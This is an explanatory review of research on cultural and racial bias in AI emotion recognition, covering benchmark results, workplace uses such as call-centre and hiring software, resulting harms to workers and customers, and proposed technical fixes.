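*Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions* (Rhue, 2018) is one of the best-known early audits of emotion software. It compared how two commercial tools, Face++ and Microsoft's Face API, scored photographs of Black and white professional basketball players. On average, Face++ rated the Black players as twice as angry as the white players, and Face API rated them as three times as contemptuous, according to Rhue's article for The Conversation, *Emotion-reading tech fails the racial bias test*.

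Some players smile more than others, so Rhue also compared players with similar smiles. Both tools still gave the Black players higher scores for negative emotions. Face++ detected a smile on both Darren Collison, who is Black, and Gordon Hayward, who is white, yet it rated Collison nearly as angry as he was happy. Microsoft's tool showed the gap when a player's expression was ambiguous, but the gap disappeared as the smile widened. Rhue told Smith Brain Trust (2022), a publication of her business school, that African Americans often have to exaggerate positive emotions to seem as positive as others. For example, she said, a sales associate may need a huge smile to come across as pleasant.

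Rhue didn't know how any of the players felt, and she compared perceived race, not culture, so her audit shows that the tools scored similar smiles differently but isn't evidence about display rules. In June 2022 Microsoft announced that it would withdraw emotion recognition from its Face service, partly because such inferences might not hold across regions and demographic groups. Anyone can now ask a general-purpose model what emotion a face shows, and most recent tests are of these models.

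Researchers often describe results from three different kinds of tests as evidence of cultural bias. Some tests check whether a model labels a face or voice as annotators do. Others check whether it can predict what people from a certain culture would feel about a situation. A few, like Rhue's, check whether a person's apparent race changes the model's answer. A model could do well on any one of these and badly on the other two.

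### Reading faces as annotators do

*Faces of Fairness* combined four popular datasets of faces into 404,755 training images and 22,858 test images. The researchers trained four image-recognition networks from scratch (MobileNet, ResNet, XceptionNet and ViT) and adapted CLIP, a model that links pictures to text. They also asked GPT-4o-mini, a small multimodal model from OpenAI, to name the expressions without training it on these images. Every model had to choose one of the six basic emotions or neutral.

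One column of the table shows accuracy on the pooled test images. The other two show the gaps in sensitivity between racial groups and between men and women, in percentage points. All three measures are averaged over the seven labels.

| Model | Accuracy | Racial gap | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 57.3% | 12.0 | 5.1 |
| ResNet | 54.7% | 12.8 | 4.3 |
| XceptionNet | 57.1% | 12.0 | 5.4 |
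| ViT | 59.2% | 14.7 | 7.3 |
| CLIP | 47.5% | 14.7 | 7.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56.6% | 13.8 | 9.7 |

The paper concludes that GPT-4o-mini and ViT are the most biased of the six and ResNet the least. To rank them, the researchers found the widest gap for any emotion on each of four fairness measures, then averaged those gaps. For GPT-4o-mini, the widest racial gap in sensitivity was 28.9 points, for surprised faces. A maximum like this is partly due to chance when some groups are tiny. Only 1.9% of the faces in the four datasets counted as Indian, and the share that counted as both Indian and surprised rounds to 0.0%.

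The averages in the table, however, show a racial gap of between 12 and 15 points for all six models, although the models differ greatly in design and GPT-4o-mini was not trained on these datasets. Learning from a dataset such as AffectNet is therefore unlikely to explain the gap in every model. Part of it may come from the images and the annotators' labels, which all six tests shared. GPT-4o-mini does stand out on gender, with a gap more than twice ResNet's.

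The racial groups are also uncertain, because a face-analysis program, DeepFace, guessed everyone's race, age and gender. If its mistakes were random, they would mix the groups and make the true gaps look smaller. The researchers also told GPT-4o-mini to pick an expression at random if it couldn't tell, so the test is a poor model of an assistant that could carry on without an estimate.

Each of the six models labelled between a fifth and slightly over a third of the sad faces as neutral. The annotators had seen sadness in those faces, so the models missed some sadness that people could see, apart from any that was hidden. This error would most affect people who show sadness mildly.

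Comparing datasets from two countries doesn't isolate culture either. *Modeling Cultural Bias in Facial Expression Recognition with Adaptive Agents* (Freire-Obregón, Santana and colleagues, 2025) reports a simulation in which simple programs learned to read one another's faces. Some programs had "Western" faces, from a Swedish set of 70 stage actors, and others had "Asian" faces, from a set of ten Japanese women. By the end of training, the Western group had an F1 of about 0.70 and the Asian group about 0.58. But, as the researchers acknowledge, the two sets also differ in resolution, lighting and how the photographers elicited the expressions, so the scores don't show how much of the gap is due to culture.

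*Bias and Fairness on Multimodal Emotion Detection Algorithms* (Schmitz, Ahmed and Cao, 2022) compared systems that used sound, text, video and every combination of them. Text alone had the least bias and accounted for most of the accuracy. The systems are old by now, but the finding is a reason not to assume that adding a camera makes an assistant fairer.

### When apparent race changes the answer

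A developer can test for racial bias without knowing how anyone feels, by changing only the person's apparent race and checking whether the system's answer changes.

*Seeing Race, Feeling Bias* (Kamruzzaman, Cercas Curry and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to emotion attribution, the task of guessing what emotion a person has. The study, partly motivated by the stereotype of the "angry Black woman", examined stereotypes about race, gender and skin tone in multimodal models. It compared the results when a model learned about the person from text, from an image or from both. Like Rhue's audit, it tests what a model assumes about a kind of person, not how well the model reads anyone's display, so a model that gave every group the same wrong answer would pass.

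A model's bias seems to depend on how it learns a speaker's race. In *Evaluating the Impact of Racial Cues on MLLMs Judgements*, Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025) had four open-source multimodal models judge how polite or offensive remarks were, indicating the speaker's race and gender either in words or with a picture. Written cues increased the bias sharply, and the models were far more likely to call the same remark "very offensive" or "not polite at all" when the text attributed it to a Black person.

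The result concerns politeness, so it may not apply to emotion. If it does, an audit that only swaps faces would miss the larger problem. The bank's assistant may have the customer's name, address and correspondence on file, and these could affect its judgement of her tone more than her face does.

### Predicting what people in a culture would feel

In the largest group of recent tests, a model gets a story or a picture and has to name the emotion that people from a particular culture would feel, rather than read anyone's expression of emotion. *Tears or Cheers?* gives the example of white lanterns, which East Asian viewers tend to associate with funerals, while people elsewhere may find them peaceful or festive.

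The benchmark in that paper, CEDAR, has 1,566 scenarios in each of seven languages: Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Japanese, Spanish and Swahili. A quarter of them come with a picture. At least five native speakers of each language chose one of 14 emotions for each scenario, and the majority answer counted as correct. The researchers tested 17 models. On the scenarios without pictures, Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best average across languages, at 47.3%, just ahead of GPT-4o at 46.6%. With pictures, the best average was 41.1%.

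Most models did best in English. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 61.8% of the English texts right but 29.6% of the Japanese ones. A shortage of training text can't fully explain such gaps, because Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o all scored higher in Swahili than in Japanese, even though there is far more Japanese text online.

The models also chose agitated or excited emotions too often and calm or subdued ones too rarely. On the texts, GPT-4o chose happiness, amusement or surprise about 14 percentage points more often than the native speakers did, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose anger, fear, disgust or pain about 11 points more often. In Japanese, the models as a group chose sadness or embarrassment about 20 points less often than Japanese speakers did.

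The overall scores are not an everyday error rate, because the researchers selected the scenarios to be difficult. They had three language models label about 42,000 scenarios in each of seven languages, then discarded any that got the same label in all seven. Later they chose those with the most disagreement between languages. Some of these scenarios surely do divide cultures. Others may have been kept because a model labeled them inconsistently across languages, in which case the selection partly reflects the models' own mistakes. Two of the three models used for filtering, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were also among those tested.

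Chen, Song and colleagues (2026), in *ArtECulture*, asked native speakers of English, Chinese and Arabic to view 6,792 artworks and choose, from a list of nine, the emotion each one evoked. About 70% of each group lived in a single country, respectively the United Kingdom, China and Egypt. The majority answer was the same in all three groups for only 13.6% of the artworks, and different in each group for 20.3%.

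Sixteen models then predicted each group's answer. The best, Gemini 3.5 Flash, was right 49.9% of the time. Every model did best on the English speakers' answers, and nearly all did worst on the Arabic speakers'. GPT-5.5, for instance, got 58.6% for English, 41.8% for Chinese and 32.0% for Arabic.

People don't always agree about art, so the fair comparison for a model is how often viewers agree with one another. On average, the most popular emotion received 71% of the votes among English speakers and 70% among Arabic speakers. The best model came within 12 points of that for English speakers but fell almost 30 points short for Arabic speakers. Because the two groups agreed among themselves about equally, noisier Arabic labels can't explain the larger gap.

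The benchmark makes each culture look more unanimous than it is because it excludes artworks on which any of the three groups had no majority. Reactions to paintings are also an odd substitute for emotions in conversation, since an assistant seldom needs to know how its user feels about a painting.

### Accounts from the people who had the feeling

In most of these benchmarks, a majority vote decides the right answer. Turdubaeva and Lee (2026), in *Dual Perspectives in Emotion Attribution*, instead used an older survey in which students described real occasions when they had felt joy, fear, anger, sadness, disgust, shame or guilt. The correct answer is the emotion the student reported.

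The researchers gave six language models, including GPT-4o, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek, 350 events from each of 15 countries. They told each model to judge every event 15 times, once as a person from each country, which produced 472,500 answers.

GPT-4o identified the emotion in 80% of the events from Austria and Malawi, but only 62% of those from China. With 350 events per country, chance could move a score by about five points either way, which is too little to explain that gap. The scores didn't split between Western and non-Western countries, since Honduras (79%) and India (78%) scored higher than the United States (73%) and Sweden (69%).

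The nationality that GPT-4o adopted hardly affected its average score, which stayed between 72% and 75%. Playing a Chinese person raised its score on Chinese events from an average of 62% to 67%, but those events were still the hardest. The models almost always recognized joyful events, but they confused guilt with shame and anger with disgust, and they often mistook anger, disgust or shame for sadness.

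The students wrote mostly in their own languages, and the models were tested on English translations. The score for China may be low because Chinese students wrote shorter accounts or because their accounts lost more meaning in translation. The survey dates from the 1990s and covers only students, so it is a poor guide to a bank's customers today. It has also been public for years and may have been in the models' training data, which would make all the scores too high.

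*Expressing Social Emotions* (Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) examines how strongly people express emotions. It starts from a survey in which 598 European Americans and Latin Americans rated, on a six-point scale, how much they would express various emotions in four everyday situations. The survey separated "engaging" emotions such as friendliness and guilt, which tie people together, from "disengaging" emotions such as pride and anger, which assert the individual. Latin Americans said they would express engaging emotions more strongly than disengaging ones, and European Americans said the reverse.

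Six models, among them GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1, then answered the same questions as a person from the United States, Mexico or Chile. Each answered every question 190 times. All six reproduced the Latin American pattern but reversed the European American one, putting friendly feelings ahead of pride and anger. This counts against the common view that models understand Americans and misunderstand everyone else. The researchers suggest that training models to please their users may have made them too agreeable to imitate a proud or irritated American.

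The models' answers also varied too little. When answering as an American, they used the equivalent of 2.8 points on the six-point scale, while the people in the survey used 4.9. An assistant that relied on such a model would underestimate how much Americans' reactions differ.

The paper's text describes guilt as engaging and anger as disengaging, but its table of emotions reverses them. This is probably a slip, but if the scoring followed the table, the results for negative emotions would need redoing. Either way, the test measures how well a model imitates a group, and a model that imitates Americans badly might still read an individual American's emotions accurately.

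### Language or culture?

A model may read Arabic speakers' feelings less accurately because it has learned less about their culture or because it handles Arabic less well. Researchers can separate these causes by asking the model about one culture in another culture's language. Chen and colleagues did this with Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, and the table gives its accuracy for each combination of culture and language.

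| Language of the prompt | English speakers' answers | Chinese speakers' answers | Arabic speakers' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 57.6% | 49.6% | 37.9% |
| Chinese | 49.0% | 38.7% | 30.0% |
| Arabic | 48.5% | 36.4% | 38.0% |

When prompted in each group's own language, the model did 19 points worse on Chinese speakers than on English speakers. Switching the Chinese questions to English cut the gap to eight points, so more than half of the apparent cultural gap came from the language of the questions. For Arabic speakers, the gap stayed at about 20 points after the same switch. This gap seems to come from the model not knowing enough about what Arabic speakers feel.

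English prompts helped in other tests too. In *Tears or Cheers?*, Gemma 3 27B got 30.5% of the Japanese picture scenarios right with Japanese prompts, 39.3% with Arabic ones and 44.1% with English ones. When Bhattacharyya and colleagues questioned their Mexican and Chilean personas in English instead of Spanish, all six models came closer to the human pattern, even though Spanish is common online. They suggest that the models learned more about Latin Americans from English text than from Spanish. If so, an assistant may understand a customer's feelings less well in her own language than in English, even if it speaks her language fluently.

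Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*, where all nine models tested scored higher in Chinese than in English. They wrote 480 test items in both languages and gave them to models including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek R1. The items asked what a person in a described scene was feeling or would feel next, whether a reaction was socially appropriate, or how serious a crisis was. GPT-5 got 63.0% in Chinese and 53.8% in English, and Gemini 2.5 Pro got 64.3% and 57.4%.

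That result shows that models don't always understand emotion best in English, but it doesn't establish that they understand Chinese people better than they understand English speakers. The researchers work in Shanghai and Beijing, and they describe the lower English scores on one task as a problem of transfer between languages, which suggests that the Chinese versions came first. If the scenes and correct answers reflect Chinese habits, the English version tests knowledge of Chinese manners, with some of the clues lost in translation.

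Lv and colleagues nevertheless describe most of the models as leaning towards English on these tasks. They base this on standardised scores, which compare each model with the other eight. A model can rank higher among the nine in English while answering fewer questions correctly in English, so a high standardised score in English is no evidence that the model works better in English.

### How close the tests come to a live assistant

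The bank's assistant has to estimate what the customer herself feels, using her voice, her words, the history of the call and perhaps her face. The table compares this task with what the tests measured.

| Test | What the model received | Who decided the right answer | What stood for culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Faces of Fairness* | Photographs of faces | Annotators | Race, guessed by software |
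| *Tears or Cheers?* | Short stories, some with a picture | Majority of native speakers | Language |
| Chen and colleagues | Works of art | Majority of native speakers | Language |
| Bhattacharyya and colleagues | A situation and a role to play | Survey of the group | Country and ethnic group |
| Lv and colleagues | Written scenes | Experts | Language |
| Turdubaeva and Lee | Written accounts of events | The person who had the feeling | Country |

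Only *Faces of Fairness* tested models on displays of emotion, and it treated the annotators' opinions as the truth. Turdubaeva and Lee used the right kind of ground truth, but their models read plain accounts of events, such as a student's description of an argument with someone close to them, rather than expressions that politeness might have shaped.

The earlier studies that did use people's own reports don't show whether an assistant misreads people from some cultures more than others. El-Tawil and colleagues worked only with English speakers and Labat and colleagues only with Dutch chats, while Cowen, Brooks and colleagues covered several regions but didn't audit a product. To find out, researchers would have to record real users from several countries talking to an assistant, ask them how they felt, and count the errors in each group.

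Tests that leave out emotional displays such as smiles are still somewhat useful, because an assistant often knows the situation. GPT-4o could name the writer's emotion from a short account about three times in four, which suggests that a model can infer a lot from events alone. It would also need to know how people in the customer's culture tend to feel about such events. These tests measure that knowledge, but not whether the model would give more weight to a customer's smile than to what it knows.

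Lv and colleagues come closest to that question with a set of written scenes in which a character conceals a feeling. In Chinese, GPT-5 recognised 66.9% of openly shown emotions but 57.6% of hidden ones. In English, it recognised only 31.9% of the hidden ones, and no model exceeded 38.3%. In one scene, a senior employee dismisses a junior colleague's proposal as immature, and the junior asks whether he has any specific suggestions. Most models took this for hurt feelings, but the experts' answer was dislike or dissatisfaction. An assistant that made the same mistake with a coolly polite customer would console her when she wanted to complain.

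Models that named emotions accurately didn't always reply well. Lv and colleagues also compared the models' responses to emotional messages in pairs and ranked them with Elo ratings. GPT-5 had the second-highest accuracy in Chinese but came last of the nine in Chinese conversation. It tended to acknowledge the feeling briefly and then offer a structured list of solutions. Kimi K2 was far less accurate at naming emotions, yet it came first in English conversation and second in Chinese. An audit of labels alone would have ranked GPT-5 above Kimi K2, even though Kimi K2 ranked higher in conversation.

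The models in these tests are older than the ones people use now. *Faces of Fairness* and Bhattacharyya and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, and the newest models tested, in *ArtECulture*, were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Their makers have since released stronger models, which may well do better. But general ability didn't help much on *ArtECulture*, where GPT-5.5 scored 44.1% overall, below the 47.0% of InternVL3.5-8B, a small open model.

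## What happens when an agent acts on a wrong reading?

The harm from a wrong reading depends on how the company uses it. Suppose the bank's assistant again mistakes its customer's polite smile for contentment. If the estimate only sets the tone of the reply, the reply sounds a little too breezy. If the bank treats a good mood as a chance to sell, the assistant offers her a credit card while her transfer is still missing. If the bank passes frustrated callers to a member of staff, the assistant doesn't transfer her.

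An agent may also mistake a calm customer who talks loudly for an angry one. The customer may then reach a member of staff who has already seen the word "angry" on the screen. The software may alert a supervisor or add a poor score to the record of the worker who took the call. A person in distress who sounds composed may get only the usual pleasantries.

A customer can object to a breezy tone because she hears it. But she will never learn that another caller, no more annoyed than she was, was transferred to a person. A worker may also see his score without seeing the reason for it. Complaints are therefore a poor measure of how often such software makes mistakes.

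### Call centres

The best-documented cases come from call centres, where the software often evaluates the worker as well as the customer. Cogito, a Boston company, sells a program that monitors calls and shows advice on the worker's screen. According to MIT News, it may interpret fast speech or interruptions as signs of annoyance, and an unusual run of long pauses as a sign of disapproval or confusion. Cogito's *Real-Time Coaching and Guidance for Your Agents* advertises automatic alerts to supervisors and coaching plans compiled from each worker's prompts.

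The insurer MetLife introduced the program at ten American call centres. A 2019 New York Times report, reprinted by the Taiwanese news site UDN, describes its use by Sprouls, a worker in Rhode Island. After every call, the program added his alerts to a dashboard that his supervisor could see. If he minimised its window, it notified the supervisor. Most of its advice was mundane. It prompted him once to be more empathetic and a few times to respond faster, according to *Need to Make a Decision Ask the Machine*, an Entrepreneur article on Magzter. MetLife's managers credited the program with a 13% rise in customer satisfaction, according to Best Practice AI, a site that collects case studies.

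The California Federation of Labor Unions gave a harsher account in 2026, when it backed a state bill against inferring workers' emotions. HR Dive reports that the legislature has since passed the bill. In a statement included in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1883* (2026), the federation alleged that MetLife and Humana, a health insurer, used the software to make sure that workers sounded happy and receptive, and that supervisors received a report on who had needed the most prompting. The press reports support the allegation that prompts were tallied at MetLife. The federation also warned that such tools "may very well fail to understand cultural nuances of expression", but it described no worker whom the software had misread for that reason.

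The cultural harm is therefore a fairly direct inference. A worker who was raised to wait a moment before answering, as a courtesy, will leave pauses. The New Yorkers at Tannen's Thanksgiving dinner would have received alerts for interrupting. In both cases the software would have measured the sound correctly but misread the speaker's attitude, and the alerts would have accumulated on the dashboard.

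In Britain, scores of this kind can affect pay. *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules* (Pannini and Benassi, 2026) reports a survey of more than 700 workers and interviews with union representatives at eight call centres. In telecoms and finance, 81.3% of call-centre agents worked under constant voice recording, which typically includes sentiment analysis. The representatives said that sentiment-related scores could change the variable part of a worker's pay by up to 40%. Some workers' scores had dropped without explanation, and many representatives suspected that the software was sensitive to accents. Managers and developers typically replied that it analysed only the technical content of the conversation. Pannini and Benassi did not test the software, so the suspicion about accents is unconfirmed. Workers felt less negative about the tools where a manager could correct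 a score, but many managers had only a limited understanding of how the algorithms worked, which must make it hard to know which scores to correct.

A misreading can also have very little effect. Qin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Customer Service Representative's Perception of the AI Assistant*, interviewed 13 representatives at a power company's call centre in Guangxi, in southern China. One complained that the emotion tool classified customers by volume alone and often labelled normal loudness as a bad attitude. This is the error that hurt group C in the invented example. Most of the representatives ignored the labels because they could hear the customer's mood. The study didn't include logs, so we don't know how often the tool was wrong. If the labels had been used to set their pay, the representatives could not have ignored them.

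The American Civil Liberties Union's *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025) against the software company Intuit describes how a wrong score can spread, although it concerns speech transcription, not emotion. It alleges that Intuit's software couldn't transcribe a deaf Pawnee woman's accent and so marked her down for straying from her script. According to the complaint, her manager realised this, but Intuit moved her from phone calls to text chat and left the software as it was. Years later she applied for promotion, sat an automated video interview and was turned down, with advice to "practice active listening". Intuit denies the allegations, according to ASE, an employers' association.

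### Job interviews

The video interview in that complaint ran on software from HireVue, a Utah company. Applicants record answers to set questions, and algorithms sort the applicants into tiers for the employer. In 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a nonprofit, complained about HireVue to the Federal Trade Commission. According to EPIC, HireVue had stated that facial expressions made up 10% to 30% of a candidate's score. EPIC also objected that candidates could not see their scores or the factors behind them.

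HireVue dropped facial analysis in March 2020 and announced the change in January 2021, according to SHRM, an association of human-resources professionals. The company said its language analysis had improved so much that facial analysis no longer added much, and its chief executive, Kevin Parker, said the feature wasn't worth the public concern. Neither reason concerned culture. Merve Hickok, a specialist in AI ethics, made the general argument to SHRM that facial expressions vary with culture, context and disability, but she didn't describe any applicants whom HireVue had misjudged.

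Training data could have caused such misjudgements. HireVue's chief data scientist said that facial movements correlated with job performance in some customer-facing roles, where smiling might matter. If a model learned this from the staff of an American shop chain, it would mark down an applicant who had grown up keeping a serious face in front of superiors, as Matsumoto and Kupperbusch's collectivist-minded participants tended to, even if she smiled readily at customers.

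No public figures show whether HireVue's models did this. An outside audit cleared the company's assessments on fairness and bias, but examined only their use in hiring early-career candidates. In 2021, after removing facial analysis, HireVue still gave a small weight to pauses and tone of voice, which also vary with culture, and was reviewing both for bias.

### Classrooms

The clearest classroom account concerns a teacher rather than a pupil. *Emotion AI at Work* (Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi, 2023) reports long interviews with her and 14 other American workers. Six of the 15 knew that their employers used emotion-reading software. Software analysed the teacher's face and voice while she taught remotely, and the results counted towards her performance metrics. Her employer told teachers that they weren't expressing themselves "the right way" and warned that they might not be rehired. She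 learned to lower her voice and control her face so that the software would not pick up stress, or her dislike of an automated lesson plan. This is one person's testimony, and she feared that the software would read her correctly.

The claim that a wrong reading harms pupils is an inference. A tool that reports confusion to the teacher will tend to miss a confused child who keeps a polite expression. It would classify the preschool children who smiled after failing as doing well, and children who hide anger from their parents may also hide it from teachers.

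### Companion and emotional-support assistants

The argument about assistants that offer company or comfort also rests on tests and arithmetic, not on documented cases of cultural misreading. GPT-5 missed most of the concealed feelings in Lv and colleagues' English scenes. A companion that misses hidden despair will reply cheerfully, and no supervisor will be there to notice the mistake.

Serious distress is also rare, which makes alerts about it hard to act on. The detector in the invented example finds 74% of the people it should find in group A and 42% in group B, and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. If each group has 10,000 users, of whom 100 are in serious distress, the detector finds 74 of them in A and 42 in B, and raises 990 false alarms in each group. Only about 7% of the alerts in A and 4% in B are right.

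A company that pays staff to check every alert will want fewer alerts. If it sets the detector to respond only to strong displays, the false-alarm rate might fall to 1% while the detector still catches 90% of open displays. It would then find about 72% of distressed users in A and 37% in B, so the gap between the groups would grow from 32 points to nearly 36.

### When the reading is correct

An agent can also cause harm when its reading is correct. Another worker interviewed by Roemmich and colleagues, a customer service representative, said that if the software classified her as not "perky enough", it prompted her to smile more. That reading may well have been right, but she had to act cheerful for the software all day, which she found exhausting.

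Some people expect to change their behaviour if software reads their emotions at work. In *Data Subjects’ Perspectives on Emotion Artificial Intelligence Use in the Workplace*, Corvite, Roemmich and colleagues analysed answers from 395 American adults. About 32% saw no benefit to themselves from such software, and some expected to fake the required emotions or quit. In an account of this research, the University of Michigan School of Information adds that trying to get a favourable reading distracts workers and worsens their performance. These were mostly reactions to hypothetical scenarios, but there is some evidence that behaviour changes in practice. Melancon (2026), in *Companies are screening job candidates with AI. Does it work?*, reports a study in which interviews with AI altered how candidates acted, not always for the better.

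The effort is probably greater for workers who learned to keep a neutral face, because they have to perform for the whole shift, while those who grew up smiling at strangers already do most of what the software rewards. A smile produced for the software is also even weaker evidence of how a worker feels.

The other loss is privacy, and greater accuracy makes it worse. The workers in the interviews objected less to employers asking about their feelings than to software inferring them. One said she wouldn't want her employer to know even that she was happy. Several described putting on a professional face to keep their feelings private. People from a culture that teaches reserve get the same protection from ordinary good manners, and an accurate reading takes it away. The interviewees were all American, so applying their views to other cultures is an extrapolation, but such software is also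 sold by companies outside the United States. The Japanese company Empath, for example, sells voice software for judging the moods of employees and customers, according to *My Boss the Computer* (2021).

This puts fairness and privacy in conflict. A developer who used the timing of smiles to detect hidden frustration in group B of the invented example could give its members the same chance of reaching a human as group A, but only by exposing feelings they had chosen not to show. Their consent may not mean much. A call-centre worker told Roemmich and colleagues that staff had to agree to camera tracking to keep their jobs, and that one co-worker quit because of it.

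### Would a person do better?

The main defence of these systems is that people also misread strangers from other cultures, as the in-group advantage shows, so the systems should be compared with human judges. Fortune (2021) cites Malcolm Gladwell's case that ordinary hiring is arbitrary and biased. Parker argued that nobody could interview 1,000 people in the same way, but an algorithm could at least judge their answers consistently. Even Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist who welcomed the end of facial analysis, told SHRM that going back to screening applications manually "would be ludicrous".

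This holds up fairly well as a claim about skill at reading strangers, since the human observers in El-Tawil and colleagues' study did no better than the models. But no study described so far has compared people and software on the same users from several cultures, with the users' own reports as the standard, so it is an open question whether software is more or less fair than people in this respect.

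People do have advantages that a test on isolated clips doesn't measure. The representatives in Guangxi knew what the customer was calling about and could ask her a question. A supervisor who works beside someone for a year will also probably come to understand her manner, while a fixed model will keep making the same mistake.

The comparison also assumes that software replaces a human reading, and often it doesn't. Supervisors at the British call centres used to listen to only a sample of calls, so most calls got no score.

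When software scores every call, random errors average out, but consistent errors remain and have more effect on how workers rank. Suppose a worker's accent lowers her score by five points out of 100 on each call, and scores otherwise vary by about 15 points from call to call. A supervisor with the same bias who hears nine calls from each worker will rank her below an equally good colleague about three times in four. Software that scores 900 calls from each worker will do so practically every time.

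The same thing happens across employers that share a model. Suppose an applicant has a 30% chance of being misread at each of five interviews. If five interviewers make their mistakes independently, the chance that all of them misread her is about one in 400. If all five employers use one model that responds to her the same way each time, the chance is 30%. The average number of misreadings is the same in both cases, but the shared model concentrates them on the same people, who can't avoid them by applying to another of the five employers.

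Real cases lie somewhere between the two. Five interviewers from one culture are likely to misread a foreigner in similar ways, so their errors aren't independent. Parker said that HireVue had thousands of customised models that were not interchangeable, but the ACLU alleges that the company customises an existing AI model to interpret candidates' answers, so the customised models could all share some errors. One advantage of a shared mistake is that a developer who finds it can correct it for every employer at once, whereas five interviewers would each have to discover their own.

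## Can the errors be reduced by better data, models or design?

Better data and training can do a lot to reduce errors for people like the loud but calm speakers of group C in the invented example. For people like group B, who hid their frustration, the more useful changes are mostly to what the agent does.

### More speakers and closer annotators

New recordings help when a system has learned from too few people who look or talk like its users. *Audio2Face-3D* (2025), a paper on avatar software, reports that adding speakers improved its emotion classifier's performance on unfamiliar voices much more than adding recordings of the same speakers. A company entering a new market would therefore do better to record many people briefly than a few actors at length.

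Outsiders also mislabel what they see or read, and changing the annotators addresses that separate problem. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* collected 729 social media posts from 123 Americans, who marked the emotions they had expressed in their own posts. Three annotators for each post shared the writer's age group, gender and race, and three others differed on at least two of these. The first group matched the writers' labels with an F1 of 0.32 and the second with 0.28, both low scores. The researchers matched people on demographic traits rather than upbringing, though, so annotators who had learned the same norms for expressing emotion as the writer might do better.

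In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, community members saw nearly every emotion more often than outsiders did, whether or not a text contained much dialect. The exception was disgust, which outsiders saw more often in the texts with the most dialect.

Nationality alone is a crude way to choose annotators. *Culturally-Aware Conversations* (2025), a benchmark of conversational style, filtered people by nationality and then asked them to describe their background and name the culture they knew best. A local annotator may recognise a smile as politeness where an outsider would label it happiness, but she still can't tell from the smile alone whether a polite customer is annoyed.

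### Building culture into the model

*Beyond Universality* presents a dataset of face videos, GCC-FER, and a model that adjusts to culture. The dataset has 23,934 clips, each labeled with one of the six basic emotions or as neutral. The 13,577 clips of people classed as African or South Asian come from YouTube, and the 10,357 clips of people classed as Caucasian or East Asian come from an older collection, DFEW.

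Software measures the strength of 20 action units in 16 frames of every clip. Averaging these over a group gives a profile of how its members' faces typically move. The system uses that profile to calculate a set of multipliers and offsets for the group. A video network reduces each new clip to a list of several hundred numbers. The system multiplies each number by the group's corresponding multiplier, adds the corresponding offset and passes the results to a classifier, which picks the label. The measured profile provides only a starting point, because training then adjusts all these values.

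The researchers scored their systems by average sensitivity across the seven labels. The video network scored 54.2% without cultural information and 61.7% with the full method. Using a separate final classifier for each group, with no facial profiles, already raised the score to 59.4%, so most of the gain came from giving the network each face's group.

That gain may have little to do with culture. Neutral faces make up 35% of the South Asian clips but 14% of the East Asian ones, so a network that is given the group can improve its accuracy by predicting "neutral" more often for South Asians. This difference could easily come from how the researchers gathered the clips. If so, a product that learned it would under-report the emotions of South Asian users.

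In a further test on DFEW, the researchers gave every clip the same average profile. The score rose from 53.1% to 58.9%, compared with 63.9% for group-specific profiles, so more than half of the improvement can't come from telling cultures apart. The researchers attribute this part to facial behaviour that cultures share. But multiplying and shifting every clip's numbers in the same way gives the classifier nothing it couldn't learn by itself, so this part probably reflects some difference in how training went.

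The researchers also conclude that their method reduces cultural bias, but their results don't establish this. They trained a separate model for each group, and scores ranged from 63.1% for Caucasian faces to 58.3% for South Asian ones. They gave no group scores for a network without the adaptation, so although the average improved, the gap between groups may not have narrowed. The adapted system still missed about half of the angry faces.

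### Whose culture?

To use such a model, an agent has to identify its user's group. It can guess from her face, name, accent or language, or ask her. A guess creates a record of her likely ethnic origin, which she may not want her bank to have, and if the guess is wrong she may never find out. A guess from faces would also put the Chinese girls adopted by American families in the same group as girls raised in China. No single group is right for the woman who moved from Seoul to Toronto at six.

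Even a correct answer would help only a little, because people within one country seem to differ far more than countries do. If the agent knows that a customer belongs to group B, it knows that people there often hide frustration, but not whether she is hiding any. It can only treat every calm face in the group as more likely to hide frustration. When the invented detector did this, its false alarms in group B rose almost sixfold, so it labeled many more contented people as annoyed.

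Language models, at least, seem to gain little from information about the writer's demographics. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, adding the writer's age, gender and race to the prompt left the typical F1 of five pooled models unchanged at 0.40.

If an agent takes culture into account, it should rely on what the user says about herself. She can name two cultures, change her answer or leave the question blank.

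### Learning one person's habits

An agent that compares a user with her own past behaviour doesn't need information about her cultural group. In *Few-shot Personalization via In-Context Learning for Speech Emotion Recognition*, Ihori, Yamane and colleagues (2025) recorded 800 native Japanese speakers acting six emotions and a neutral state. Their model received a few labelled examples from the same speaker before it classified a new sentence.

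Without examples, the model identified 66.4% of the average speaker's emotions. Personalising it with one example of each of the seven states raised this to 75.7%, and raised accuracy for the speaker it understood worst from 37.4% to 47.1%. Before personalisation, accuracy for the best-understood speaker was 90%, so results varied widely even among people of the same nationality and language.

Neutral examples alone helped much less, with four raising the average only to 69.9%. Still, a recording of ordinary speech might be enough for someone in group C.

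To help someone in group B, the system would need examples of her hiding annoyance, labelled as annoyance, and only she can supply those labels. If the system labels the examples itself, it will label her polite smiles as contentment and become more confident in that mistake. Ihori and colleagues asked their speakers to make their emotions clear, so the experiment doesn't show whether personal examples help with masked feelings. The method also suits a companion app better than a bank, which may hear from a customer once a year and would have to store samples of her angry voice.

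### Training against the widest gap

Ordinary training minimises a model's average error, so a model can do well overall but badly on a smaller group. Developers can add a penalty for the gap in error between groups, as Pang, Gao and colleagues (2026) did in *ERM-MinMaxGAP* for male and female speakers of English, Japanese and German.

In each batch of training examples, their method calculates the average loss for women and for men in each language. It finds the language with the widest gap and adds the square of that gap to the ordinary loss:

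total loss = average loss + λ × (widest gap)²

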